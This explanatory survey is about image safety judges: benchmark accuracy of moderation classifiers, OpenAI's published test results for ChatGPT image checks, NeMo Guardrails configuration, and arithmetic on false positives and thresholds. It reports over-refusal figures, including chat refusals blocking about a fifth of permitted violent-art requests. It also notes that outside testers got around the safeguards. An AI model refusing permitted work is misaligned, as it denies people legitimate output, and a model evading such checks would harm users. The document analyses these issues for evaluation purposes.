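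Three of the researchers labeled the images. Two looked at each image, and the third voted if they disagreed. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was only 0.47. They also dropped 2,786 images they could not classify as safe or unsafe, such as those that were blurry or had unreadable text. That was 13% of the real images and 29% of the generated ones. The final set has 6,098 safe images and 4,048 unsafe ones.

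The comparison covered five small classifiers and three general vision-language models. Most of them could be scored on sexual content, where the F1 scores were:

| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MultiHeaded (trained on generated images) | 0.69 | 0.82 |
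| LLaVA | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4V | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Training data explains part of the pattern. NudeNet and LAION's detector were trained on real images and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on generated images and did better on them. Stable Diffusion's checker also did worse on generated images, even though it was built to check them.

Across all 11 categories, GPT-4V scored 0.71, InstructBLIP 0.56 and LLaVA 0.55. GPT-4V's overall scores on real and generated images were almost the same, but its scores in some categories differed widely between the two. Its F1 for hateful images fell from 0.56 on real ones to 0.25 on generated ones, while its F1 for political images rose from 0.61 to 0.91.

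Artistic style seems to be one reason for the difference. When Qu and colleagues used an image generator to make realistic unsafe pictures look like oil paintings, three older classifiers generally detected fewer of them as the style became stronger. The experiment used only 17 original pictures. The researchers call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in artistic form. They labeled the images in UnsafeBench by content regardless of style, so a judge that was more lenient towards paintings would score lower even if an operator wanted that leniency.

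### A comparison from August 2026

Wang and colleagues, who built SafeAtlas-VL, compared their judges with ten others. The table gives F1 scores for the largest version of each judge on three image-only tests. These include HarmImageTest, made by the GuardReasoner-VL team, and SafeAtlas-Bench, made by Wang and colleagues.

| Judge | HarmImageTest | LlavaGuard's test | SafeAtlas-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
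| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| ProGuard-7B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| LLaVAShield-7B | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| SafeGuard-VL-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety-4B | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision-11B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

SafeAtlas Guard had the most consistent results, but no judge came first on all three tests. LlavaGuard and SafeAtlas Guard each did best on their own team's test, as we would expect if each had learned its team's idea of "unsafe". SafeAtlas Guard also had an advantage on the other tests because its developers chose a separate threshold for each one, using validation images from the same source where available.

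Meta built the two Llama Guard models to check conversations, so their scores are good evidence against using them on images alone, but weak evidence of how well they check conversations.

This comparison leaves out the large commercial models. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, evaluates two from 2025 on six image-only tests covering subjects such as weapons, violence and hateful memes. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.78, while the best SingGuard model averaged 0.91. GuardReasoner-VL averaged 0.86, far above its scores in the table, so scores can vary more between tests than between judges.

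On UnsafeBench, one of the six tests, GPT-5.1 scored 0.54 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.50, both well below GPT-4V's 0.71 from two years earlier. The newer models are probably not worse at recognizing unsafe images. Qu and colleagues, who tested GPT-4V, took a majority vote over three prompts and counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe". SingGuard's developers, who tested the newer models, used a single answer format and marked any answer without a readable verdict as wrong. These differences may account for much of the gap, and they make it risky to compare scores from different papers even when the dataset has the same name.

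### Models against human moderators

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professional reviewers on 1,500 social media videos. The researchers work for Zefr, which helps advertisers keep their ads away from unwanted content. The videos fall into three groups of 500, covering drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. People and models reviewed up to the first minute of each video, along with its title, description and sound. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video features alcohol, and a single "yes" flagged the video.

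| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 98% | 97% | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 85% | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 87% | 86% | 0.86 | $459 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were both right on roughly 88% of videos, but they tended to make opposite errors. Gemini missed about 20 of the 823 videos it should have flagged and wrongly flagged about 150 of the other 677. GPT-4o missed about 140 and wrongly flagged about 50. These counts are estimates calculated from the published figures. The reviewers cost about 65 cents per video and Flash-Lite about 2 cents.

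The human score is probably too high because the final labels came from the reviewers' own decisions, a sample of which a senior colleague checked. Levi and colleagues don't report how often two reviewers working independently agreed. The reviewers made some mistakes that the models avoided. One reviewer failed to flag a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter, which every model flagged. But every model also flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content.

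These results apply only partly to an image judge, because children's content is harmless in itself and the models could often rely on text. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.86 from text alone. Adding images helped most for death, injury and conflict, where it raised the model's score from 0.79 to 0.91.

A newer study, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), compares models with the moderation service of the social network Bluesky, using 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and images. Two of the researchers labeled every post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disputes. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.81, much higher than UnsafeBench's. Bluesky applies six kinds of label automatically, including those for nudity and graphic media, and leaves three others, including the one for threats, to human moderators.

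In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% broke the rules. Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of these, and 55% of the posts it flagged broke the rules. GPT-5.6 caught 58%, and 31% of the posts it flagged broke the rules. Bluesky's service caught only 12%, but every post it flagged broke the rules. Because only about 27 posts broke the rules, catching one more would raise the share caught by almost four percentage points. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the gap between the models and Bluesky's service is large.

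Bluesky's moderators may never have seen most of the posts Bluesky missed, whereas the models had to judge every one, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini is five times as good as a human moderator. The researchers also disagreed with about 16% of Bluesky's flags in a separate sample, so some of the "misses" may reflect different readings of the rules. Still, running a commercial model on all 4,000 posts cost between $17 and $63, or at most about 1.6 cents per post, which makes it affordable to check posts that no moderator would reach.

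### Whether a judge can be controlled

In October 2026, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, argued that correct verdicts are not enough. A model can give the right answer for a bad reason, and its developers may be unable to correct it without causing other errors. They propose to measure four more things:

- whether a simple classifier can read a safety signal from the model's internal activity
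- whether that signal depends on the picture and text together
- whether editing the signal changes it, or the model's behavior, as intended
- whether the same edit leaves harmless cases alone

Researchers tested LlavaGuard and Qwen3.5-9B on pictures and texts that are harmful only in combination. In Qwen, a simple classifier identified the type of case with 88% accuracy, but the signal was just as strong without the picture, so it seems to have come mostly from the text. In LlavaGuard, they found a signal that almost vanished without the picture.

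The researchers edited the signals with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Restricting four to eight features in LlavaGuard removed the signal for hidden harm without affecting harmless cases. Restricting only one feature made harmless cases look openly harmful. The researchers found no setting that worked for Qwen.

The effect on what LlavaGuard wrote was much smaller. In 200 conversations where a harmless-looking picture and text could lead to an unsafe answer, the edit reduced unsafe answers from 95.5% to 92% according to one model grader, and from 91% to 83.5% according to another. Park and colleagues present their measurements as a supplement to ordinary accuracy tests.

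The case for using internal measurements to decide whether to show an image is weak so far. In this experiment, LlavaGuard was answering users, and the researchers suppressed its signal for harm. An image judge needs that signal to reach its verdict, so suppressing it could make the judge miss more violating images. Operators who rent a judge from another company can't edit its internal activity. Even if they could, they would still need labeled images to find out whether the edit had improved the verdicts.

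Suppose two judges are equally accurate under an operator's policy, and both wrongly withhold a historical painting of a field hospital. The operator then adds an exception for historical art. If only one judge now allows the painting and still blocks gratuitous gore, it is clearly the better choice, but the operator could not have learned this from accuracy scores under the original policy.

Operators can test this kind of control from the outside. Some of the paired cases used by He and colleagues differ only in one rule, so the verdict may need to change. Others present the same rules in a different order, so the verdict should stay the same. Under rule changes, JudiAct scored 70% and the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 18%. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge still reports a danger when a picture is replaced with a blank one of the same size. Existing judges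 often did, which suggests that some of their correct verdicts on real pictures don't depend on what the pictures show.

### Questions to ask about an accuracy figure

F1 scores depend on the mix of images in the test. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 on random Bluesky posts and 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already flagged. The second score is barely higher than the 0.91 a judge would have scored by flagging everything, because 84% of those posts were violating.

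Some test sets leave out borderline images. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) takes images from UnsafeBench, scores their risk with an OpenAI moderation tool, and keeps only the safe ones with the lowest scores and the unsafe ones with the highest. This suits its purpose of testing how image editors respond to clearly unsafe pictures, but a judge would probably appear much more accurate on these 660 images than on the full set. SafeAtlas-VL also discards images if the two models that label them disagree. A separate score for disputed images would be more informative than leaving them out.

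GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o labeled the images in SafeAtlas-VL, and OpenAI uses a model grader for its own image checks. Agreement between models is not strong evidence that they are right. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), three models compared how strongly two pictures expressed a value. Their kappa (agreement beyond chance) with one another was 0.55, but with the human majority it was 0.30 for the best model and below 0.15 for the other two. The models rarely judged the two pictures to be about equal, though people often did. The task was not about safety, and people also disagreed with one another considerably, but models that label safety tests could also share a bias.

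A judge's score can depend on whether it was trained on the policy used in the test. SingGuard's training data included images from UnsafeBench, though not the ones in the test, so its score of 0.80 there partly reflects training on the same labelers' standards. Majumdar and colleagues tested models without such training. On random Bluesky posts, a Llama Guard model had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Giving the Llama Guard model Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

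## The final check in deployed image generators

People create four billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). In ChatGPT, a vision-language model checks images before users see them. OpenAI tested these checks for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and for Images 2.5 in September, and published the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its products. The two tests don't cover the current version, Images 2.6, which launched in November and has its own card listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

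### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a friend and asks ChatGPT to paint the friend as a casualty in the field hospital. With Images 2.5, the request goes through four steps:

1. **The request.** A language model compares the user's words with OpenAI's policy. If it finds a violation, ChatGPT refuses and the generator never runs.
2. **The uploaded photograph.** A second model checks all the text and images on their way to the generator. OpenAI also analyzes the photograph and the request together, because a harmless photograph can become the raw material for a malicious edit.
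3. **Generation.** The generator paints the scene, perhaps leaving out most of the blood.
4. **The finished picture.** The model from step 2 checks the painting and blocks it if it violates the policy.

The model in steps 2 and 4 is the image judge. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoning model and describes it as a multimodal model trained to reason about content policies.

In *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI announced tighter restrictions for requests that include pictures of real people, especially on nudity and graphic violence. The painting might therefore pass with an invented patient but be blocked if the request includes the friend's photograph.

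OpenAI has used a judge of this kind since that launch in March 2025. It trained a reasoning model to work directly from human-written safety rules, and also used the model during development to find ambiguities in those rules. The product's system card (OpenAI, 2025) describes an output check that combines a reasoning monitor with classifiers for child sexual abuse material.

Neither 2026 card gives the judge's size, the full text of its policy or the time it takes. The judge can't be very slow, though, because one version of Images 2.6 can generate a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. A method like CLUE, which needed at least 22 seconds per image, would take several times longer than that.

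### What changed between April and September

In April, OpenAI used text classifiers to check the request. By September it had moved to policy checks based on language models, which probably make the rules easier to change.

The joint analysis of the uploaded image and the request was also new in September. It could catch harmful combinations like the rooftop photograph and the remark about falling.

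The third change concerns the judge, which OpenAI described in April as trained to reason about "content policies" and in September as trained to reason about "prompt intent and content policies". OpenAI doesn't explain how the judge uses intent, or whether it receives the user's request when it checks the finished picture. Knowing the intent could make it stricter with a suspicious request or more lenient with an educational one. The published results don't show the effect of this change separately from the others, because OpenAI introduced a new generator at the same time.

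### The Images 2.0 test

For the April test, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce violating images in every safety category it tracks. A separate grader model then classified each resulting picture as breaking the policy or not. For each violating picture, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt check would have stopped the request and whether the image judge would have stopped the picture.

OpenAI tested two modes. One of them, thinking mode, adds reasoning and tools, such as web search, to image generation. It produced so few violating images on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

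| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Only the prompt check caught | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| At least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
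| Safe outcomes, out of all images | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

The figures of 87.3% and 76.9% are the judge's own recall. The safe outcomes in the last row depend much more on the generator. In thinking mode, 93% of the pictures were acceptable before any check, so the product would have scored high even with a poor judge.

The two checks overlapped a good deal. In standard mode, both caught 469 of the 685 violating images, the image check alone caught another 129, and the prompt check alone caught 60. But they didn't tend to miss the same images. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have missed about

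$$685 \times \frac{87}{685} \times \frac{156}{685} \approx 20$$

images, where 87 and 156 are the numbers that the image check and the prompt check missed. The actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58.

This is close to the best case for using two checks, since a second check that missed the same images as the first would add nothing. It also makes sense because one check uses the user's words and the other uses the image. A harmless-sounding prompt can produce a gory image, and a revealing request can produce an image that looks ordinary.

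OpenAI's counts also make it possible to work out how often a violating image would have reached the user with different checks in place:

| Checks in use | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt check only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Image check only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.87% | 0.84% |

If an operator can run only one check, these results favor checking the image. An operator that already checks prompts would also benefit from adding the image check, which removed 83% of the remaining unsafe outcomes in standard mode and 76% in thinking mode. However, an operator that checks only the image pays to generate images that nobody will see.

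### Why fewer bad images can go with lower recall

Thinking mode produced less than a third as many violating images per attempt, but the judge caught a smaller share of them. OpenAI attributes the lower rate of violating images to training that taught the generator to turn bad requests into safe pictures. It doesn't explain why the judge caught a smaller share.

The most likely reason is that thinking mode mostly removes the easy cases. A generator that recognizes a blatant request will tone it down, so the violating images that remain tend to be subtle, and these are also harder for a judge.

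Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the judge catches 95% of obvious violations and 70% of subtle ones, whichever mode produced them, and OpenAI runs 1,000 prompts in each mode:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious violations | 160 | 20 |
| Subtle violations | 60 | 50 |
| Judge catches | 152 + 42 = 194 | 19 + 35 = 54 |
| Recall | 88% | 77% |
| Judge misses | 26 | 16 |

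With thinking mode, the judge's recall is 11 points lower, even though the judge is equally good in both columns and has fewer violations to miss. The prompt check's recall fell by 29 points, which also fits this explanation, because we would expect a drop if most of the remaining violations came from requests that sounded harmless.

Mistakes by the grader could also have lowered the measured recall. If the grader wrongly labeled 1% of permitted images as violating, about 25 of the 685 images labeled violating in standard mode would actually be permitted, compared with about 65 of the 464 in thinking mode, which had far more permitted images. If the judge correctly passed all of these, its true recall would be about 91% in standard mode and 90% in thinking mode, and the gap between the modes would almost disappear.

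OpenAI doesn't publish the grader's error rate, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from bad labels. Bad labels are unlikely to explain all of it, since the same correction would still leave the prompt check at 80% in one mode and 56% in the other.

A judge's recall can fall after an operator upgrades the generator, even if the judge has not changed. The share of all attempts that end with a violating image shown to the user is a better measure of whether users are worse off, and here it barely differed between the modes.

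### The Images 2.5 test

In September, OpenAI reported results by category for two new generators, called Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 as a baseline. Each prompt had one of three outcomes: a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The share of unsafe outcomes that the system blocked is then:

$$\text{share blocked} = \frac{\text{blocked}}{\text{blocked} + \text{unsafe shown}}$$

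The first three columns of figures are OpenAI's results for Sunburst, and the last three apply this formula to each generator:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe shown | Share blocked, Sunburst | Share blocked, Flare | Share blocked, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
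| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% | 86% | 90% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% | 89% | 90% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% | 74% | 80% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% | 93% | 92% |

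The share of prompts blocked measures the whole system, so it is not the judge's recall. OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked whichever check stopped it, including checks that run before an image is generated. Some of the prompts stopped by those early checks might have led to an acceptable image, but the table still counts these blocks as successes. This matters most for sexual content, where the system blocked nearly nine in ten prompts.

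Wrongdoing was the weakest category for all three generators. A possible reason is that pictures that help someone commit a crime often look harmless, as with the fabricated records and diagrams in *FVH-Bench*, whereas nudity is usually visible at a glance. OpenAI doesn't describe the images that got through, so this can't be confirmed. The gap is probably real. The published percentages fit a set of 245 wrongdoing prompts, with 25 blocked and 7 leading to an unsafe picture. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 60% to 90%, still well below 99%.

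Other differences in the table may be due to chance. The extremism results are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. If so, the apparent improvement from 89% to 100% comes from a single picture. OpenAI compared the generators using a test that counts only the prompts on which their outcomes differed. Sunburst and Flare produced significantly more safe pictures than Images 2.0 overall, but there was no significant difference, overall or in any category, in how often users would have seen an unsafe one. The new generators therefore seem to produce fewer unsafe pictures for the checks to catch, but it remains unproven that users would see fewer of them.

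Results from the two cards are also hard to compare. In April, Images 2.0 let through a violating image on 0.87% of attempts in standard mode. In September, the figure for the same product was 1.64%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which could come from the prompts, the grader or the configuration.

### Limits of OpenAI's evidence

For the April test, OpenAI ran the grader ten times on each picture with high reasoning effort and used the consensus. Repeating the judgment should remove most random errors, but it can't remove errors the grader makes every time. OpenAI doesn't report how often people agreed with the resulting labels.

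A bigger problem is that the grader and the judge may miss the same violations. Both are models applying OpenAI's policy, and they may have learned from similar data. If neither recognizes a certain hate symbol, pictures of it count as permitted, and the judge's measured recall doesn't fall. If the grader and both checks had all missed another 50 violating images in standard mode, the true combined recall would be 658 of 735, or 90%, instead of 96%.

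OpenAI also doesn't define "consensus". If at least nine of the ten judgments had to agree before a picture counted as violating, the test would leave out many borderline pictures, which are the ones a judge is most likely to miss. A simple majority would keep more of them.

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 both describe moving from matching pictures against a list of categories to assessing the real risk of a harmful result. That seems a better standard for deciding what to block, but it requires more judgment, so the lack of a comparison with human judgments matters more.

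All the prompts were adversarial, so the results don't measure how often ordinary users see violating images. The judge might do better in normal use, where fewer people are trying to get a forbidden picture, and worse against someone whose approach differs from anything in a fixed set of prompts. Outside testers still obtained gory and sexualized images from ChatGPT in 2026, according to the BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

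Neither card gives a false-positive rate, although OpenAI had reported on mistaken refusals in 2025. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether 87.3% is a good result, since a judge can reach any recall by withholding more pictures. The rate matters more with two checks because either one can block a permitted picture. At four billion images a week, wrongly withholding one permitted picture in a thousand would block about four million each week.

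### A policy for dangerous biology

An image generator that can render dense, accurate text can also produce clear instructions. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI tried to make it produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biological toxins or other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and found that a limited number were accurate enough to potentially help.

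OpenAI responded by applying the safeguards it uses for models with "high" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and the safety reasoning model checks everything that enters or leaves the generator against this policy. If any image violates it, generation stops.

Unlike recognizing gore, this task requires the judge to read the text in a picture, understand a technical diagram and decide whether the information would help someone cause harm. The danger of a diagram might depend on one label or a small line of text being correct, so the loss of detail when a model shrinks an image could matter more here than in most categories.

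OpenAI tested the judge on 772 images in this risk category and reports that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its systems for checking text about biological risks. OpenAI gives no figures for either system in the card, so this is weak evidence about how many dangerous images the judge would miss.

In addition to the live check, OpenAI reviews conversations afterwards, using human reviewers and reasoning models with strong biological knowledge. This review also uses the image judge's findings. If it detects a pattern of misuse, OpenAI may suspend the account. A later review can't take back a picture that a user has already saved, but it can consider several requests together, which helps because a single picture may show only a harmless fragment.

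For Images 2.5, OpenAI measured the generator's knowledge more directly, using existing tests for language models. It told the generator to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer, then graded the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the "high" level in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological image policy as a precaution.

OpenAI tested for cybersecurity risk in September, though in April it had treated that risk as negligible because an image generator can't write and run code. It may have added the test because a picture can still contain code or instructions for a person to copy.

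### Output checks from other products and providers

For its video generator, Sora 2, OpenAI describes automated systems that scan frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. The transcripts leave out tone of voice, which GuardReasoner-Omni can take into account.

OpenAI applies stricter thresholds to videos that appear in Sora 2's social feed. It makes sense to accept more false positives there, because a video recommended to strangers can do more harm than one only its creator sees, and creators could still watch videos kept out of the feed by mistake.

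Developers who build their own products can use OpenAI's free moderation model, described in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It accepts text and images, and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. The scores let a developer set different thresholds for violence and sexual content. The model also reports whether the text or the image triggered each category, so a developer could treat an alarming request that produced a harmless image differently from an ordinary request that produced a violating one.

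In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a separate classifier that detects child sexual abuse material in images. Unlike the image generators' cards, it has a section on precision in live use, which is much more useful to an operator than precision on a test set.

Google has disclosed far more about one image judge, ShieldGemma 2, than OpenAI has about its own. Anyone can download the model, and Google has published its rules, scoring formula and test results. An outside team can therefore run it on new pictures and measure both kinds of error, as SafeEditBench did. But the release of ShieldGemma 2 doesn't show how Google checks images in its own products, where it may use a different model with different rules and thresholds, and may combine it with other checks.

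Disclosure can also be minimal for an open model. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* from CompVis, the research group that shared Stable Diffusion's checker, lists CLIP as the parent model and describes the checker as able to identify "NSFW" images. Most of the other fields, including the developer and the license, read "More information needed". Access to the model matters more than the card, because it let Qu and colleagues measure the checker's errors. People outside OpenAI can measure the errors of ChatGPT's judge only by sending requests to the whole product.

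### Adding a final check with NeMo Guardrails

A developer who doesn't want to build the surrounding software can use NeMo Guardrails, an open library from NVIDIA. It runs checks, called rails, at fixed points in a conversation. Input rails check what the user sends, and output rails check what the product is about to return. NVIDIA states that a vision model can serve as the judge for both, but the configuration in its tutorial covers only the input side:

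1. The developer lists two models, one that answers the user and one that acts as the judge.
2. A line in the settings tells the library to run the judge on each incoming message.
3. A second file contains the judge's prompt, including the categories of unsafe content and the required answer format.
4. The library converts the judge's "safe" or "unsafe" into a decision to continue or stop.

To check finished pictures, the developer would need an equivalent setting for output and a new prompt, because the tutorial's prompt has the judge look for unsafe content in the user's message rather than in a picture the product has made. The developer would also have to make sure the judge receives the picture itself, since the tutorial's main model returns only text.

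The policy would also need revising. The tutorial names 12 categories, such as "Hate" and "Sexual Content", without defining them. None covers gore. The closest is "Violent Crimes", which doesn't apply to a surgeon operating on a wounded soldier, so the judge would have little basis for withholding even a gratuitously bloody version of the field hospital image. The developer can replace the list or exclude categories without any retraining.

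The tutorial uses GPT-4o mini both to answer the user and to judge the message. This keeps the example simple, but a real product would be safer with two different models, since a model that fails to recognize a symbol when answering will probably also fail when judging.

NVIDIA also offers a trained judge, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. In NVIDIA's *Vision Content Safety*, a sample request combines a photograph with the question "How can I steal money from here?", and the model returns "unsafe" with the category "Criminal Planning/Confessions". The developer can ask for the verdict alone or with the categories, and can include a custom policy that lists allowed and disallowed behavior.

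The sample policy covers how an assistant should behave in conversation, with rules such as providing "factual, truthful information". A developer checking pictures would have to write a policy on what an image may show, then test whether the model follows it. Nemotron did poorly on images alone in the August 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues. A judge trained mainly to assess what users ask may need further training before it can serve as the last check on a finished picture, or the developer may need a different model.

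## Images withheld by mistake

A judge can catch almost nine in ten violating images and still be wrong about most of the images it withholds, because permitted images are usually far more common than violating ones.

OpenAI measured 87.3% recall for the image check on Images 2.0. This example assumes that one image in a thousand is violating and that the judge withholds 1% of permitted images. Out of a million images, the judge would withhold 873 of the 1,000 violating images and 9,990 of the 999,000 permitted ones. Only about 8% of the withheld images would be violating.

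With *r* for recall, *b* for the base rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the calculation is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1 - b)}$$

In the next table, recall stays at 87.3% and the two assumptions change. The last row uses a base rate of 2.7%, which is the share of rule-breaking posts among the random Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues labeled.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Violating images caught | Permitted images withheld | Precision |
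|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 873 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 873 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 873 | 100 | 90% |
| 2.7% | 1% | 23,571 | 9,730 | 71% |

Better recall would barely improve precision. A judge that caught all 1,000 violating images in the first row would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. The judge has to withhold fewer permitted images by mistake if most of the images it withholds are to be actual violations.

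The product can be usable despite low precision, since 99% of permitted images in the first row reach the user. But the mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. A nurse preparing teaching material or a historian of field hospitals may regularly have permitted images withheld, while this may never happen to someone who makes birthday cards.

### Recovering an unpublished false-positive rate

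Many papers report recall and accuracy but no false-positive rate. If the test contains equal numbers of violating and permitted images, the missing figure is easy to recover. Accuracy is then the average of the judge's success on the two halves:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + (1 - f)}{2}$$

and so

$$f = 1 - (2 \times \text{accuracy} - \text{recall})$$

Wang and colleagues at Meta tested CLUE on about 700 images of each kind. With the 76-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 94.8% and recall 95.9%, which gives 1 − (1.896 − 0.959), or about 6%. These are the results for all four models, rounded because the two halves were only roughly equal:

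| Model | False-positive rate, plain prompt | False-positive rate, CLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1% | 16% |
| InternVL2-8B | 1% | 16% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 47% | 21% |
| InternVL2-76B | 9% | 6% |

With CLUE, the two larger models missed fewer unsafe images and withheld fewer safe ones. The two small models caught a much larger share of the unsafe images, but they also withheld far more safe ones.

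The safe images were meant to be borderline, so CLUE would presumably withhold a smaller share of ordinary pictures, but the test can't show how much smaller. A judge that made no mistakes on 700 permitted images could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.4%, and it would take roughly 3,000 permitted images without a mistake to be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.1%. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the difference between 0.4% and 0.1% matters a great deal.

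### OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o images

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) appears to give the fullest public figures on mistaken refusals in a deployed image generator. OpenAI tested the product with three sets of requests. Outside testers wrote the first set while trying to get past the safeguards, a model generated the second, and the third contained text prompts meant to reflect real use.

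OpenAI reported how often permitted requests went through and how often the product avoided a violating output. It measured both with the image tool's own checks and again after allowing the chat model to refuse requests as well:

| Test set | Permitted requests that went through, tool's checks only | The same, with chat refusals | No violating output, tool's checks only | The same, with chat refusals |
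|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 94.1% | 85.6% | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Model-generated | 89.9% | 83.0% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| Realistic prompts | 99.6% | 99.3% | 92.9% | 93.2% |

On the testers' requests, chat refusals improved safety by 1.6 percentage points and stopped another 8.5% of permitted requests. On realistic prompts, they barely changed either figure. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests in each set were permitted, so we can't calculate how many acceptable images the chat model prevented for each violating one.

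Among the testers' requests, the share of permitted ones that went through fell most for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, from 91.7% to 79.5%, while violating outputs fell from 8.6% to 4.8%. OpenAI's policy generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional contexts, so the field hospital painting would probably have been permitted, but the product turned down about a fifth of permitted requests in this group. For erotic content, the share of permitted requests that went through fell only from 91.2% to 88.4%.

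OpenAI's figures for the "tool's checks" don't separate the check that blocks prompts from the one that blocks finished pictures. Together, the checks stopped 0.4% of permitted requests on realistic prompts, so the image judge stopped at most 0.4% of them, and possibly far fewer.

The figures also count requests rather than pictures. A permitted request can produce a violating picture, and a judge that correctly withholds it may appear to have refused a permitted request. If a judge mistakenly withholds an acceptable picture that came from a bad request, the mistake would not appear in these scores.

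Even withholding 0.4% of permitted images by mistake would be a high rate where violations are rare. If one image in a thousand were a violation and recall were 87.3%, as in the later product, more than four in five withheld images would be ones that should have been shown. This estimate combines figures from two generations of the product, so it is only a rough guide to either.

### Choosing a threshold

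Lowering a judge's threshold trades missed violations for false positives, so the best setting depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. These invented results are for a million images, 1,000 of them violating. The last two columns add up the harm, counting each permitted image withheld as 1:

| Threshold | Violating images shown | Permitted images withheld | Total harm if showing a violating image counts as 10,000 | Total harm if it counts as 1 |
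|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 500 | 3,000,500 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 127 | 9,990 | 1,279,990 | 10,117 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 80,000 | 280,000 | 80,020 |

The fourth column is closer to the case of child sexual abuse material. Showing one such image is so harmful that an operator should accept many false positives to prevent it, and 0.1 is the best of the three settings. The fifth column is closer to the case of swimwear on a general-purpose site, where showing a picture that breaks the dress code does little harm, and 0.9 is best.

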